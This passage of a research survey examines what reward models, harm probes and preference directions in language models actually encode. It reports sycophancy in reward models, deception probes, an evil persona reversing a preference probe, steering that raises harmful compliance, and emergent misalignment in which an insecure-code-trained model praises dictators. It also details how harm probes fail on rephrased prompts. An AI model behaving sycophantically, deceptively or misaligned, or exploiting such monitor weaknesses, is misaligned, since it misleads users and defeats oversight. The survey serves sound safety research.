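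In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on reward models that had learned from safety comparisons. They ranked 16,384 features by how differently they responded to preferred and rejected answers, had GPT-4o rate the top features for relevance to safety, and kept 32 that received the highest rating. This selection partly explains why the remaining features look like concepts. The reward model may also depend on features that the filter removed as spurious.

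GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory themes. Yet the feature was more active in the preferred responses, which are usually the safer ones. Perhaps it responds to any discussion of harm, including refusals that name the harm. If so, GPT-4o's label has the right topic but the wrong attitude towards it, and that attitude is what distinguishes safe responses from unsafe ones. When Shi and colleagues used the features to choose which training comparisons to alter, the retrained models' accuracy changed much more on safety than on chat, so the features were still specific to safety in that respect.

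A third study, *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), suggests that useful directions are easy to find. It took sparse features from general language models instead of trained reward models, selected the 256 directions that differed most between good and bad responses, and trained a small reward head on them. With Gemma-2-9B, the head was 94.4% accurate on safety comparisons, 90.2% on adversarial prompts and 93.6% on truthfulness. With random directions, accuracy was only 1.4 to 2.9 points lower. Information about which response is better must therefore be spread widely through the activations, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the selected directions are special.

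Named concepts also tend to cover only a small part of the embedding space. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model propose 15 dimensions on which people might prefer one chatbot response to another, then found a direction for each in a frozen embedding model. Together, the directions accounted for about 6% of the variance in the differences between two responses' embeddings. For moral dilemmas, films and wines, the figure was 14% to 17%. A reward head trained on such embeddings could put most of its weight on differences that the named concepts don't cover.

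### Where in the network the preference appears

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) adapted several interpretability tools to reward models and tested them on two 8-billion-parameter models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Skywork has an ordinary reward head. ArmoRM produces 19 scores and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt. It therefore has no single reward direction w, so Nadaf used the average of the 19 directions.

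One tool projects the residual stream onto w after every layer, as if the network ended there. This gives the gap between the preferred and rejected responses at each layer. Nadaf recorded where this gap first reached half its final size, using 695 pairs for each model. In Skywork, the average was 90% to 93% of the network's depth for each of the four kinds of pair (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity). In ArmoRM, the averages ranged from 64% to 78%, and the depth varied much more from pair to pair.

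Nadaf interprets the Skywork result as a single preference mechanism near the output, but the tool only detects information that already lies along w. Earlier layers may distinguish good responses from bad ones in other directions, which later layers turn towards w. SARM shows that a good reward model doesn't need the upper half of the network. It scored 73.6 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark without those layers, compared with 71.8 for the complete Skywork model. However, SARM's lower layers had been trained for the task, so its score doesn't show how early Skywork computes a preference.

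### Attribution and cause

Attribution ranks blocks by importance, using each block's share of the score. In Skywork, the last few MLP blocks contribute the most. The last one was among the ten largest contributors in at least 198 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness.

Unlike attribution, activation patching tests whether a block causally affects the score. Nadaf ran the network on the preferred response, replaced one block's output with its output for the rejected response, let the later blocks recompute, and measured the change in score. If attribution identified the important blocks, its ranking of blocks should agree with the ranking from patching. The average rank correlation between them was −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

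These averages come from only three pairs per model, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. The individual correlations ranged from −0.445 to +0.125.

The patching method also has problems. On the helpfulness pair, patching Skywork's first MLP block changed the score by 30.3 points, while the average gap between preferred and rejected responses of this kind was 6.4. A patch that made the preferred response look like the rejected one would only remove this gap. The much larger change suggests that the patch put the network into a state that neither response produces. This is plausible because the method matches tokens by position, so patching an early block mixes two unrelated texts.

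Patching the late MLP blocks had almost no effect. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, meaning that parallel paths compensate for the change. But no block comes after the last MLP, so only the final normalisation could compensate for patching it. A likelier reason is that the method replaces only the positions that both texts have. If the rejected response was shorter, the last token of the preferred response kept its original activation, and the reward head uses only that token.

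Attribution and patching measure different things. An early block can be essential because everything later depends on it, even if its own output has almost no component along w. But Nadaf's correlations are a poor estimate of how much the two measures differ in reward models generally.

### Why the dose-response lines are straight

Nadaf also looked for directions that represent concepts. For each of six concepts, Nadaf averaged the difference between the internal states for texts with and without the property, then scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction v. The alignment of v is the cosine of the angle between v and w. Nadaf then added αv to the internal state for values of α from −2 to 2 and measured how the score changed.

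| Concept | Alignment with w in Skywork | Slope of the score | Slope divided by alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The score changed along nearly perfect straight lines, which Nadaf considers strong evidence that the network represents the agreement concept as a linear direction. But if the addition happens at the final layer, the lines have to be straight:

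r(h + αv) − r(h) = α (w · v) = α × |w| × alignment.

This holds for any v, including a random one. Slope divided by alignment should also be the same for every concept, because it equals the length of w, and the last column is indeed nearly constant. The library adds concept directions at the final layer by default, and the experiments used a shortcut function that takes only the model as input, so Nadaf almost certainly added the directions there. The straight lines therefore confirm that the reward head is linear but give no evidence about concepts. Adding the directions at a middle layer would be a real test, since the later layers could make the line curve.

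The alignments are more informative, because values of 0.25 to 0.34 are far above the 0.016 or so that a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically have. But confidence and hedging both have positive alignments, even though they are near opposites. The texts chosen to show each property may have shared something else that Skywork rewards, such as being more complete.

In Nadaf's tests on whole texts, Skywork gave lower scores to more confident wording and to longer versions of the same content, even though confidence and verbosity had positive alignments. It also penalised flattering agreement with a false claim, although agreement had a positive alignment. Nadaf reconciles these two results by distinguishing agreement on substance from flattery. Each test used only two or three pairs, so neither the alignments nor the tests establish what Skywork rewards.

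### Do internal features keep their meaning on unfamiliar data?

Proving that a feature affects the score would still not show that it is the right feature. In the earlier straight-line example, intervening on length would change the score both at 100 words, where longer is better, and at 800 words, where longer is worse. A causal test on familiar responses can't distinguish this proxy from a structured concept. Researchers have to repeat the test on responses where the proxy and the concept would give different scores.

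The most thorough work of this kind is by Fein and colleagues, who remove bias directions, including the one for length mentioned earlier. If p is a unit vector along a bias direction, full removal replaces h with h − (p · h)p. Because the head is linear, this is equivalent to leaving h alone and replacing w with w − (w · p)p. *BiasReducer* (2026) also changes only w, using responses from a new dataset without preference labels.

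Fein and colleagues built their length direction from school mathematics answers, then tested it on RewardBench 2, which also covers safety and chat. As expected, the rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.611 to 0.067 in the older DeBERTa model, which favoured long responses, and rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, in a newer Skywork model that had penalised padding. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

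A direction found in mathematics therefore also controls much of the effect of length in other subjects, at least in DeBERTa. This is good evidence that the model applies a proxy feature consistently, since separate local fits should need a different correction in each region. The consistency has limits, though. Fein and colleagues found that the choice of data matters for best-of-n on open-ended prompts, so they built a new direction from prompts of that kind. They also report that some smaller or differently trained reward models encode one bias along several directions.

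Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how strongly the reward model's preferred confidence level correlated with correctness. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 in Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, where they carried mostly bias. It lowered the correlation from 0.350 to 0.129 in Skywork's Llama model, where they carried a good deal of useful information.

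Fein and colleagues measured sycophancy by taking questions that each reward model had judged correctly and adding a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. No linear correction reduced this without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other loss. A 2026 study by Beigi and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, may help explain why. It found that responses exploiting sycophancy and responses exploiting length occupy almost the same region of a reward model's internal space, and that a detector trained on one also recognises the other. A direction labelled "length" may therefore also contain some sycophancy.

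The gap between decoding and control also appears in general language models. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found directions that detected sycophancy and related biases on held-out datasets, but subtracting them reversed only 7% to 20% of the answers that the biases had changed. Random directions reversed under 5%, so the bias directions did have a real effect.

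Sparse features may hold up slightly better than full activations on unfamiliar data. Liu and colleagues compared a reward head trained on sparse features with one trained on full activations, and the two were almost equally accurate on familiar comparisons. They then used each head to filter responses written by a policy. The policy trained on the sparse head's selection scored 1.2 points higher on safety, 0.9 on adversarial prompts and 0.3 on truthfulness. These differences are small, and the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to more stable features, because generated and training responses look more similar in the sparse space. But that similarity could also arise because the 256 selected directions leave out much of what distinguishes the two sets, including differences that affect quality.

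To show that a reward model has a structured concept of quality, a study would need to find a direction inside the model that tracks correctness in a new subject while length, tone and format stay fixed. MRMBench trains and tests its probes on the same datasets, and the sparse-feature studies rely on names that a language model assigned to examples. The internal evidence is therefore moderately strong for a consistent length proxy in some reward models, but a general concept of quality remains largely untested.

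## Do value classifiers and preference probes track the same concept in new contexts?

Researchers have tested classifiers of harm more thoroughly than classifiers of quality, because public collections of harmful requests let them train on one dataset and test on several others. Many of these harm classifiers are linear probes on a language model's activations, and a reward head is linear too. If the model represents harm in the same way across datasets, a linear probe should be able to find that representation.

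### Training and testing a harm probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs harmful and harmless requests through a language model and records each request's activations at one layer as a list of numbers x. Logistic regression then finds weights w and a constant b that make the score w · x + b high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. This doesn't change the language model, and a few hundred examples are usually enough. The researcher can then keep the probe fixed and change the requests, the language model, or the persona (the character that a prompt tells the model to play).

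Probes are usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of harmful requests that the probe correctly flags against the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, as the flagging threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change AUROC or pairwise accuracy, but it can change which requests a filter flags, because a filter compares each score to a fixed threshold.

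A classifier can also have a high AUROC and still miss many harmful requests. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.94 means the two averages are 2.2 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags only 1% of harmless requests then catches 45% of the harmful ones.

### Good rankings and unreliable thresholds

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted a harm direction for each of 12 small language models, using 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. On harmful requests from two other datasets, the average AUROC was at least 0.96, and no model scored below 0.941. The directions worked almost equally well in versions of the models without their refusal mechanism, so they were probably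 not just detecting that a model was about to refuse.

With false alarms limited to 1%, the directions caught about 80% of harmful requests on average. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 on the same test but caught only 30%.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether probes still work when the language model changes. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which have only learned to predict text, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The training prompts came from XSTest, in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" On types of prompt left out of training, the probes' AUROC was 0.88 to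 0.93 in the base models and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 in the successors.

The probes kept their accuracy although the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. A probe's score changes only with movement along w, so part of a rotation can leave it unaffected. In a simple model with two round clouds of points, a 30° rotation would preserve cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the classes. For the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the simple model predicted 82% to 86%, and the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation. But probes don't always transfer between models. Llorente-Saguer found that chat training rotated the harm direction in Gemma-3 by 73°. In the chat model, the base model's direction caught 17.5% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 75.1% for a direction fitted to the chat model.

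A change of prompts caused more trouble. Tsatsos tested the base models' probes on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and benign prompts that sound harmful, and added some ordinary instructions. With the default threshold, where the estimated probability of harm is 50%, the four probes gave these results:

| Type of prompt | Share flagged as harmful |
|---|---|
| Toxic | 59% to 81% |
| Benign but alarming | 29% to 42% |
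| Ordinary instructions | 0% to 3% |

A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, which had lower scores overall.

These findings are compatible with Llorente-Saguer's. The results differ mostly because the harmless prompts were different. Telling harmful requests from ordinary instructions is easy, and Tsatsos's probes did it well too. AUROC also doesn't depend on a threshold. If every score on a new dataset is 3 points lower, the AUROC stays the same, but a fixed threshold misses many more harmful prompts. The ranking also got worse on OR-Bench, however, where the AUROC for telling toxic prompts from benign ones that sound alarming was 0.67 to 0.84, so thresholds don't explain the whole difference.

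Llorente-Saguer tested alarming but safe prompts from XSTest, and the average AUROC was at least 0.975. But the harmful prompts in this test came from other datasets, so the harmful and safe prompts could differ in form as well as in harm. The directions separated one harmful dataset from these alarming prompts slightly better than from ordinary instructions (0.979 against 0.961), though we would expect the opposite if alarming content were the main difficulty. Form can matter a great deal in such tests. All the AdvBench requests end in a full stop and Alpaca's instructions usually don't, which was enough to separate the two almost perfectly until Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation.

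### Words or harm?

A probe should do better than a classifier that sees only the text. Tsatsos trained such a classifier on short character sequences. It reached an AUROC of 0.73 on XSTest, well below the probes, and 0.64 on OR-Bench, where one probe beat it by only 0.03. The probes therefore detect more than vocabulary, but part of what they detect is the appearance of harm, so they seem to mix the right concept with a proxy feature. Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels, since OR-Bench uses its own moderation process to decide which prompts are benign.

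Probes can do much worse when the harmful and harmless examples in their training data also differ in form. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Gemma-3-27B to distinguish the ForbiddenQuestions dataset from Alpaca's instructions. It was 99.4% accurate on new examples from the same two datasets, but it flagged none of the harmful requests in HarmBench. It had probably learned in part to tell questions from instructions, and so classified harmful instructions as harmless. Simple classifiers based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on data similar to the training data.

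Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The errors predictably followed the phrasing, which is strong evidence that these probes relied on a proxy feature.

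The same probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. Tsatsos's probes, trained on safe and unsafe prompts with the same alarming words, flagged a smaller share of the alarming but benign prompts in OR-Bench. The test sets differ, but the results suggest that matched training examples reduce the probes' reliance on alarming words without removing it.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes an earlier result from the same series, in which linear probes distinguished moral from neutral text at the first layer of the language model OLMo-2. The model has had little chance to combine words into a judgement by that layer, so a probe that works there may need little more than vocabulary.

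### Measuring what a model prefers

Language models also show preferences of their own: when offered two tasks, they reliably choose some kinds over others. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B for an internal direction that represents these preferences.

They measured preferences with a method from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. They presented pairs in both orders and gave each outcome a utility that varies from choice to choice around a mean μ, with variance σ². If the variation is normal and independent,

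P(x beats y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model chooses x 84% of the time. The formula resembles the Bradley–Terry model, except that each outcome has its own amount of noise.

Utility functions fit the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that value systems emerge with scale. But consistency doesn't show what a model values, since a model that always chose the outcome with the longer description would never produce a cycle either.

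Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities to choices among 6,000 tasks, including mathematics problems, everyday requests and harmful requests. They then trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from the model's internal state at the end of the request.

### Three tests of the preference direction

Gilg and colleagues call a representation evaluative if it encodes how favourable something is to the model, and not just a descriptive property such as its topic. They tested whether their direction predicts preferences in new contexts, changes when the preferences change, and affects the model's choices.

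On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training, the correlations on that topic's tasks were 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen. As a text-only baseline, they trained a similar probe on an embedding model, which represents what a task is about but has no access to Gemma's or Qwen's internal states. This baseline did worse, and the gap was larger on new topics. The preference probe also separated true statements from false ones, although it was trained only on task choices.

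Prompts such as "you adore cheese" changed the models' choices, and the probe's scores changed with them (a correlation of about 0.95 on tasks about the prompt's subject). In a harder test, the researchers gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about its interests. They compared the probe's scores when that sentence expressed a liking for a subject and when it expressed a dislike. The task that matched the edited interest had the largest score difference of the 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

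To steer Gemma's choices, the researchers added the direction to its activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. At the strengths they tested, this moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering produced no comparable result in Qwen, so the causal evidence is strong only for Gemma.

In Gemma, the direction affects more than choices between tasks. When Gilg and colleagues added it throughout a harmful prompt, compliance rose from 0% to 65%.

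### The same direction under an evil persona

Next, Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, a persona used in research on emergent misalignment. They gave it pairs of finished responses on the same topic, one harmful and one benign, and subtracted the benign response's score from the harmful one's.

| | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference probe | −4.52 | +1.15 |
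| Text-only baseline | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The preference probe's sign flipped under the evil persona, but the baseline's did not. This suggests that the probe's direction tracks what the current persona favours rather than harm itself. The direction may therefore represent a structured concept of preference, but it would fail as a harm detector when one is most needed, which is when the model adopts a harmful persona.

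However, the flip appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the probe at the end of a response. In Qwen, the gap between harmful and benign responses shrank towards zero without reversing. The baseline's sign also flipped in a different test, which compared true and false statements when the prompt told the model to lie. So the wording of a prompt can sometimes be enough to reverse a probe.

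The default assistant's probe transferred to the evil persona's choices, but weakly. The persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, while the probe's predictions correlated with them at 0.24, which explains only about 6% of their variation. When the researchers created a sadistic persona in Qwen by further training instead of a prompt, transfer between it and the default assistant was close to zero in both directions.

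### Do probes built from personas transfer better?

If personas shape a model's behaviour, directions based on personas might detect that behaviour more reliably than directions based on one labelled dataset. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested this idea for deception and sycophancy in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, mainly using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For deception, they had the model play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker, and asked each character the same questions. They averaged the model's activations for each character and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the characters differed most. They then described each new response by its position along the top three directions and trained a probe on those three numbers.

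This improved transfer between most pairs of datasets, especially where ordinary probes had transferred poorly, but sometimes reduced accuracy when the training and test data came from the same dataset. Both effects make sense if a probe limited to three numbers learns fewer of a dataset's quirks. Directions based on deceptive and sycophantic characters together also helped probes transfer from one behaviour to the other.

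Ordinary probes for sycophancy transferred well within two groups of datasets but poorly between them, so one "sycophancy" direction may cover several behaviours. But three of the five sycophancy datasets came from the same benchmark, so the grouping could also reflect their format. The sycophancy test sets had only 22 to 40 examples. With 20 examples of each class, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single improvement.

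### Delphi's compound judgements

Models trained directly on moral judgements provide a broader test, because they must combine an action with its circumstances. The best-known example is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, built Delphi by training an 11-billion-parameter language model on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly from American crowdworkers. Its answers agreed with people's on 92.8% of unseen examples. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

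Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested 259 situations that add context to a simple action in the later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. The added context always moved Delphi's judgement in the same direction as people's, and the size of the change matched in 74.5% of cases. These results would be hard to achieve by memorising verdicts on actions.

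The same ability failed on extreme combinations. Jiang and colleagues give the example of "performing genocide if it creates jobs", where Delphi could fail to weigh a modest benefit against an enormous harm. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes them as saying that Delphi also struggled to judge potentially unlawful acts, and that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. These errors fit a proxy rule that a good purpose makes any act more acceptable, however serious. Such a rule would work in most everyday situations, where the stakes on both sides are similar.

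Other errors look more like reactions to particular words. In Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan report that an early version of Delphi rated violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children as immoral. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, Delphi labeled becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". A single consistent rule is unlikely to explain both labels, which are closer to what a piecewise fit would produce.

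Allen and Karlan also asked Delphi about spending on Christmas presents for one's children. Delphi classified $15 as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Allen and Karlan see a bias towards the rich in these answers, but the answers at least change in a sensible direction as the amount grows.

These examples don't show how often Delphi failed, because members of the public were looking for failures and submitted millions of queries. Optimising against a reward model likewise finds rare errors that ordinary tests miss. Jiang and colleagues later collected new judgements on many of these queries and retrained the model. The retrained model wrongly rejected 0.7% of statements about human rights, down from 1.3%. In a separate version, they combined Delphi with explicit moral rules, which raised accuracy on adversarial cases by 3.7 points but lowered it on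 ordinary ones by 2.0.

### Moral judgement when circumstances change

More recent language models can reach the same verdicts as people but change them for different reasons. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which the only way to prevent harm is to break a moral rule. They then made the benefits explicit, described the suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with a relative. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Most models reacted most strongly to explicit benefits, while people in a survey reacted most strongly to a relative's involvement.

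Agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not predict agreement on these changes. OpenHermes, an older model, matched people's verdicts on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its changes under vivid descriptions correlated with theirs at 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 50% of the original verdicts, but its changes for dilemmas involving relatives correlated with people's at only 0.09. The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so a correlation below about 0.4 is hard to distinguish from zero. Still, the results suggest that a test of fixed verdicts can fail to show whether a model has learned the considerations behind them.

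Morally irrelevant details can also change models' judgements. Zhang (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, inserted unrelated emotional stories and images into moral questions and found shifts of more than 30%, even in clear-cut cases. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) varied the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed. Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o-mini became more willing to act as the ratio improved when the dilemma was presented as text, but this effect was much weaker when it was presented as an image. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to the ratio in both formats. A model that miscounted the people in an image would show the same loss of sensitivity, so the result isn't clear evidence of a missing moral concept.

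Models can also be too decisive. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Takemoto of dilemmas about self-driving cars. Larger models mostly chose the same side as people, but they made the same choice nearly every time, even where people's choices were mixed. A reward model with this tendency could rank responses correctly and still exaggerate the differences between their scores, which matters when a policy is trained on those scores.

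Some evidence supports transfer. *MoralReason* (2025) trained language models to reason according to a named moral theory and tested them on unfamiliar dilemmas. Scores for agreement with the theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties. However, a theory that people can state in words is easier to extend to new cases than their everyday judgements, because the theory itself determines how it applies.

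## How much of a reward model's structure comes from pretraining?

Comparisons leave many scores undetermined, but a reward model still scores every response. The base model, the language model from which developers built the reward model, most likely determines those scores, because nearly all of the reward model's weights start at the base model's values. If so, reward models with different base models should disagree systematically on inputs that the comparisons don't cover, even after training on the same data.

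### Scoring every word

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studied ten open reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama and 256,000 for Gemma, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The result therefore doesn't depend on which answers a researcher thought to try.

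One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one from a Llama model and one from a Gemma model. The Llama version gave its highest score to "freedom" and the Gemma version to "love". The lowest-scoring items differed even more, with Gemma's being mostly slurs and words for violence and Llama's mostly fragments of computer code.

The researchers also had the models score more than 7,000 things, people and concepts that website visitors had ranked through 1.8 million pairwise choices. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors. Ignoring ties, this means two reward models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way, while a reward model and the visitors did so for about 65%. The visitors were not a representative sample and answered a slightly different question, so the disagreement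 among the models is more informative than their disagreement with the visitors.

This first study could not establish how much of the disagreement came from the base model. Base model alone explained 27% of the variation in how similar two models' rankings were, but it added little once the analysis also included the models' leaderboard positions. The two factors are hard to separate because the three highest-placed models were all large Gemma models and the next six were all Llama models.

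Some of the patterns may have come from the labels. Both the developer's models gave very low scores to words for certain minority groups, and Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear disproportionately in rejected responses. A preference for common words is more likely to come from pretraining, which teaches a model how often words occur. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word is, eight of the ten models still scored common words higher as answers to "the worst thing ever", although only two did for "the best thing ever".

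### Freedom or love

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied the same ten reward models again, using a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two categories. Agency covers individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion covers relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). Half of their 54 prompts were requests for the best thing and half were requests for the worst.

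When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If both families' rankings were normally distributed with the same spread, a ranking drawn from the family that favoured a category would be higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time. Both families still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

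The differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, as they should if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. In a second dictionary, with five moral categories, the differences for care words also reversed. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the model family that ranked the words higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst thing, so these differences are hard to interpret as values. The 54 prompts are rewordings of only two questions, so they show that the agency and communion result doesn't depend on phrasing, but they don't test whether it extends to other kinds of question.

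The same split appears in the base models. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns as answers. Llama favoured agency and Gemma communion, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions. The pretrained-only versions had seen no preference training, so the split must have started in pretraining.

They also treated the difference between two language models, π₁ and π₂, as an implicit reward model, as if developers had trained the second from the first. The score of a word then depends on the ratio π₂ / π₁. Taken directly, this ratio is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever write. If one model gives a token a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the other 10⁻¹², the ratio is 1,000. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

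score = ½(π₁ + π₂) × ln(π₂ / π₁).

A word with a probability of 1% in Gemma and 40% in Llama would score 0.76, while the junk token would score almost zero. From Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size.

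### How much preference data weakens the bias?

The ten public reward models differ in more than their base models. For example, three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same comparisons, settings and Bradley–Terry loss.

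In the run with about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the first measurement, after 1,000 training steps of 16 comparisons each. Training on the labels led the Gemma-based model to score agency words such as "choice" higher and the Llama-based model to score communion words such as "families" higher. But the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, before the end of the first of two passes through the data, and further training on the same comparisons didn't close it.

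The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the number of comparisons grew. On subsets of a second dataset, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to largely remove the gap. The choice of dataset mattered little.

There were two exceptions. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion more than the Gemma-based one did, and the gap between it and the Llama-based model remained at the largest amount of data. A public pair of reward models built on Llama and Gemma also showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had added a loss term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its biases. The researchers' own runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Training every weight might remove the bias with less data, but they did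 not test this.

These results are good evidence that reward models have structured behaviour outside the comparison data, and that its content comes from the base model, not the labels. The models' disagreements follow the model family across developers and sizes, whereas scattered local fits would make them vary from one training run to the next. This pattern also fits the earlier finding that reward models from different pretraining runs disagree more than those that share one. Like a proxy feature, an inherited bias is consistent and therefore predictable. But it can exist without any matching correlation in the comparisons, so a developer who inspected only the preference data would not find it.

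The size of the effect on ordinary answers is unknown. Preference datasets consist mostly of full responses, so a one-word answer is an unusual input, and the base model probably influences scores most where the labels constrain them least. Christian and colleagues also searched for longer high-scoring answers in the 2025 study and found similar themes. But many of those answers were ungrammatical strings, such as one that placed "authentic Love" among unrelated words and punctuation, so they were no closer to normal responses. Neither study trained a policy against the reward models to see whether its everyday answers would favour freedom or love. The results show where a preference comes from, but they don't show that it is mistaken, because there is no correct answer to what the greatest thing is.

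### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment gives less direct evidence, because it concerns language models that write responses rather than score them. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

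The training data fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "behave badly", and contain no examples of how to answer a question about dictators. A piecewise fit would have left those answers unchanged. The broad change in behavior suggests that the model already had a general representation of bad conduct and that training used it.

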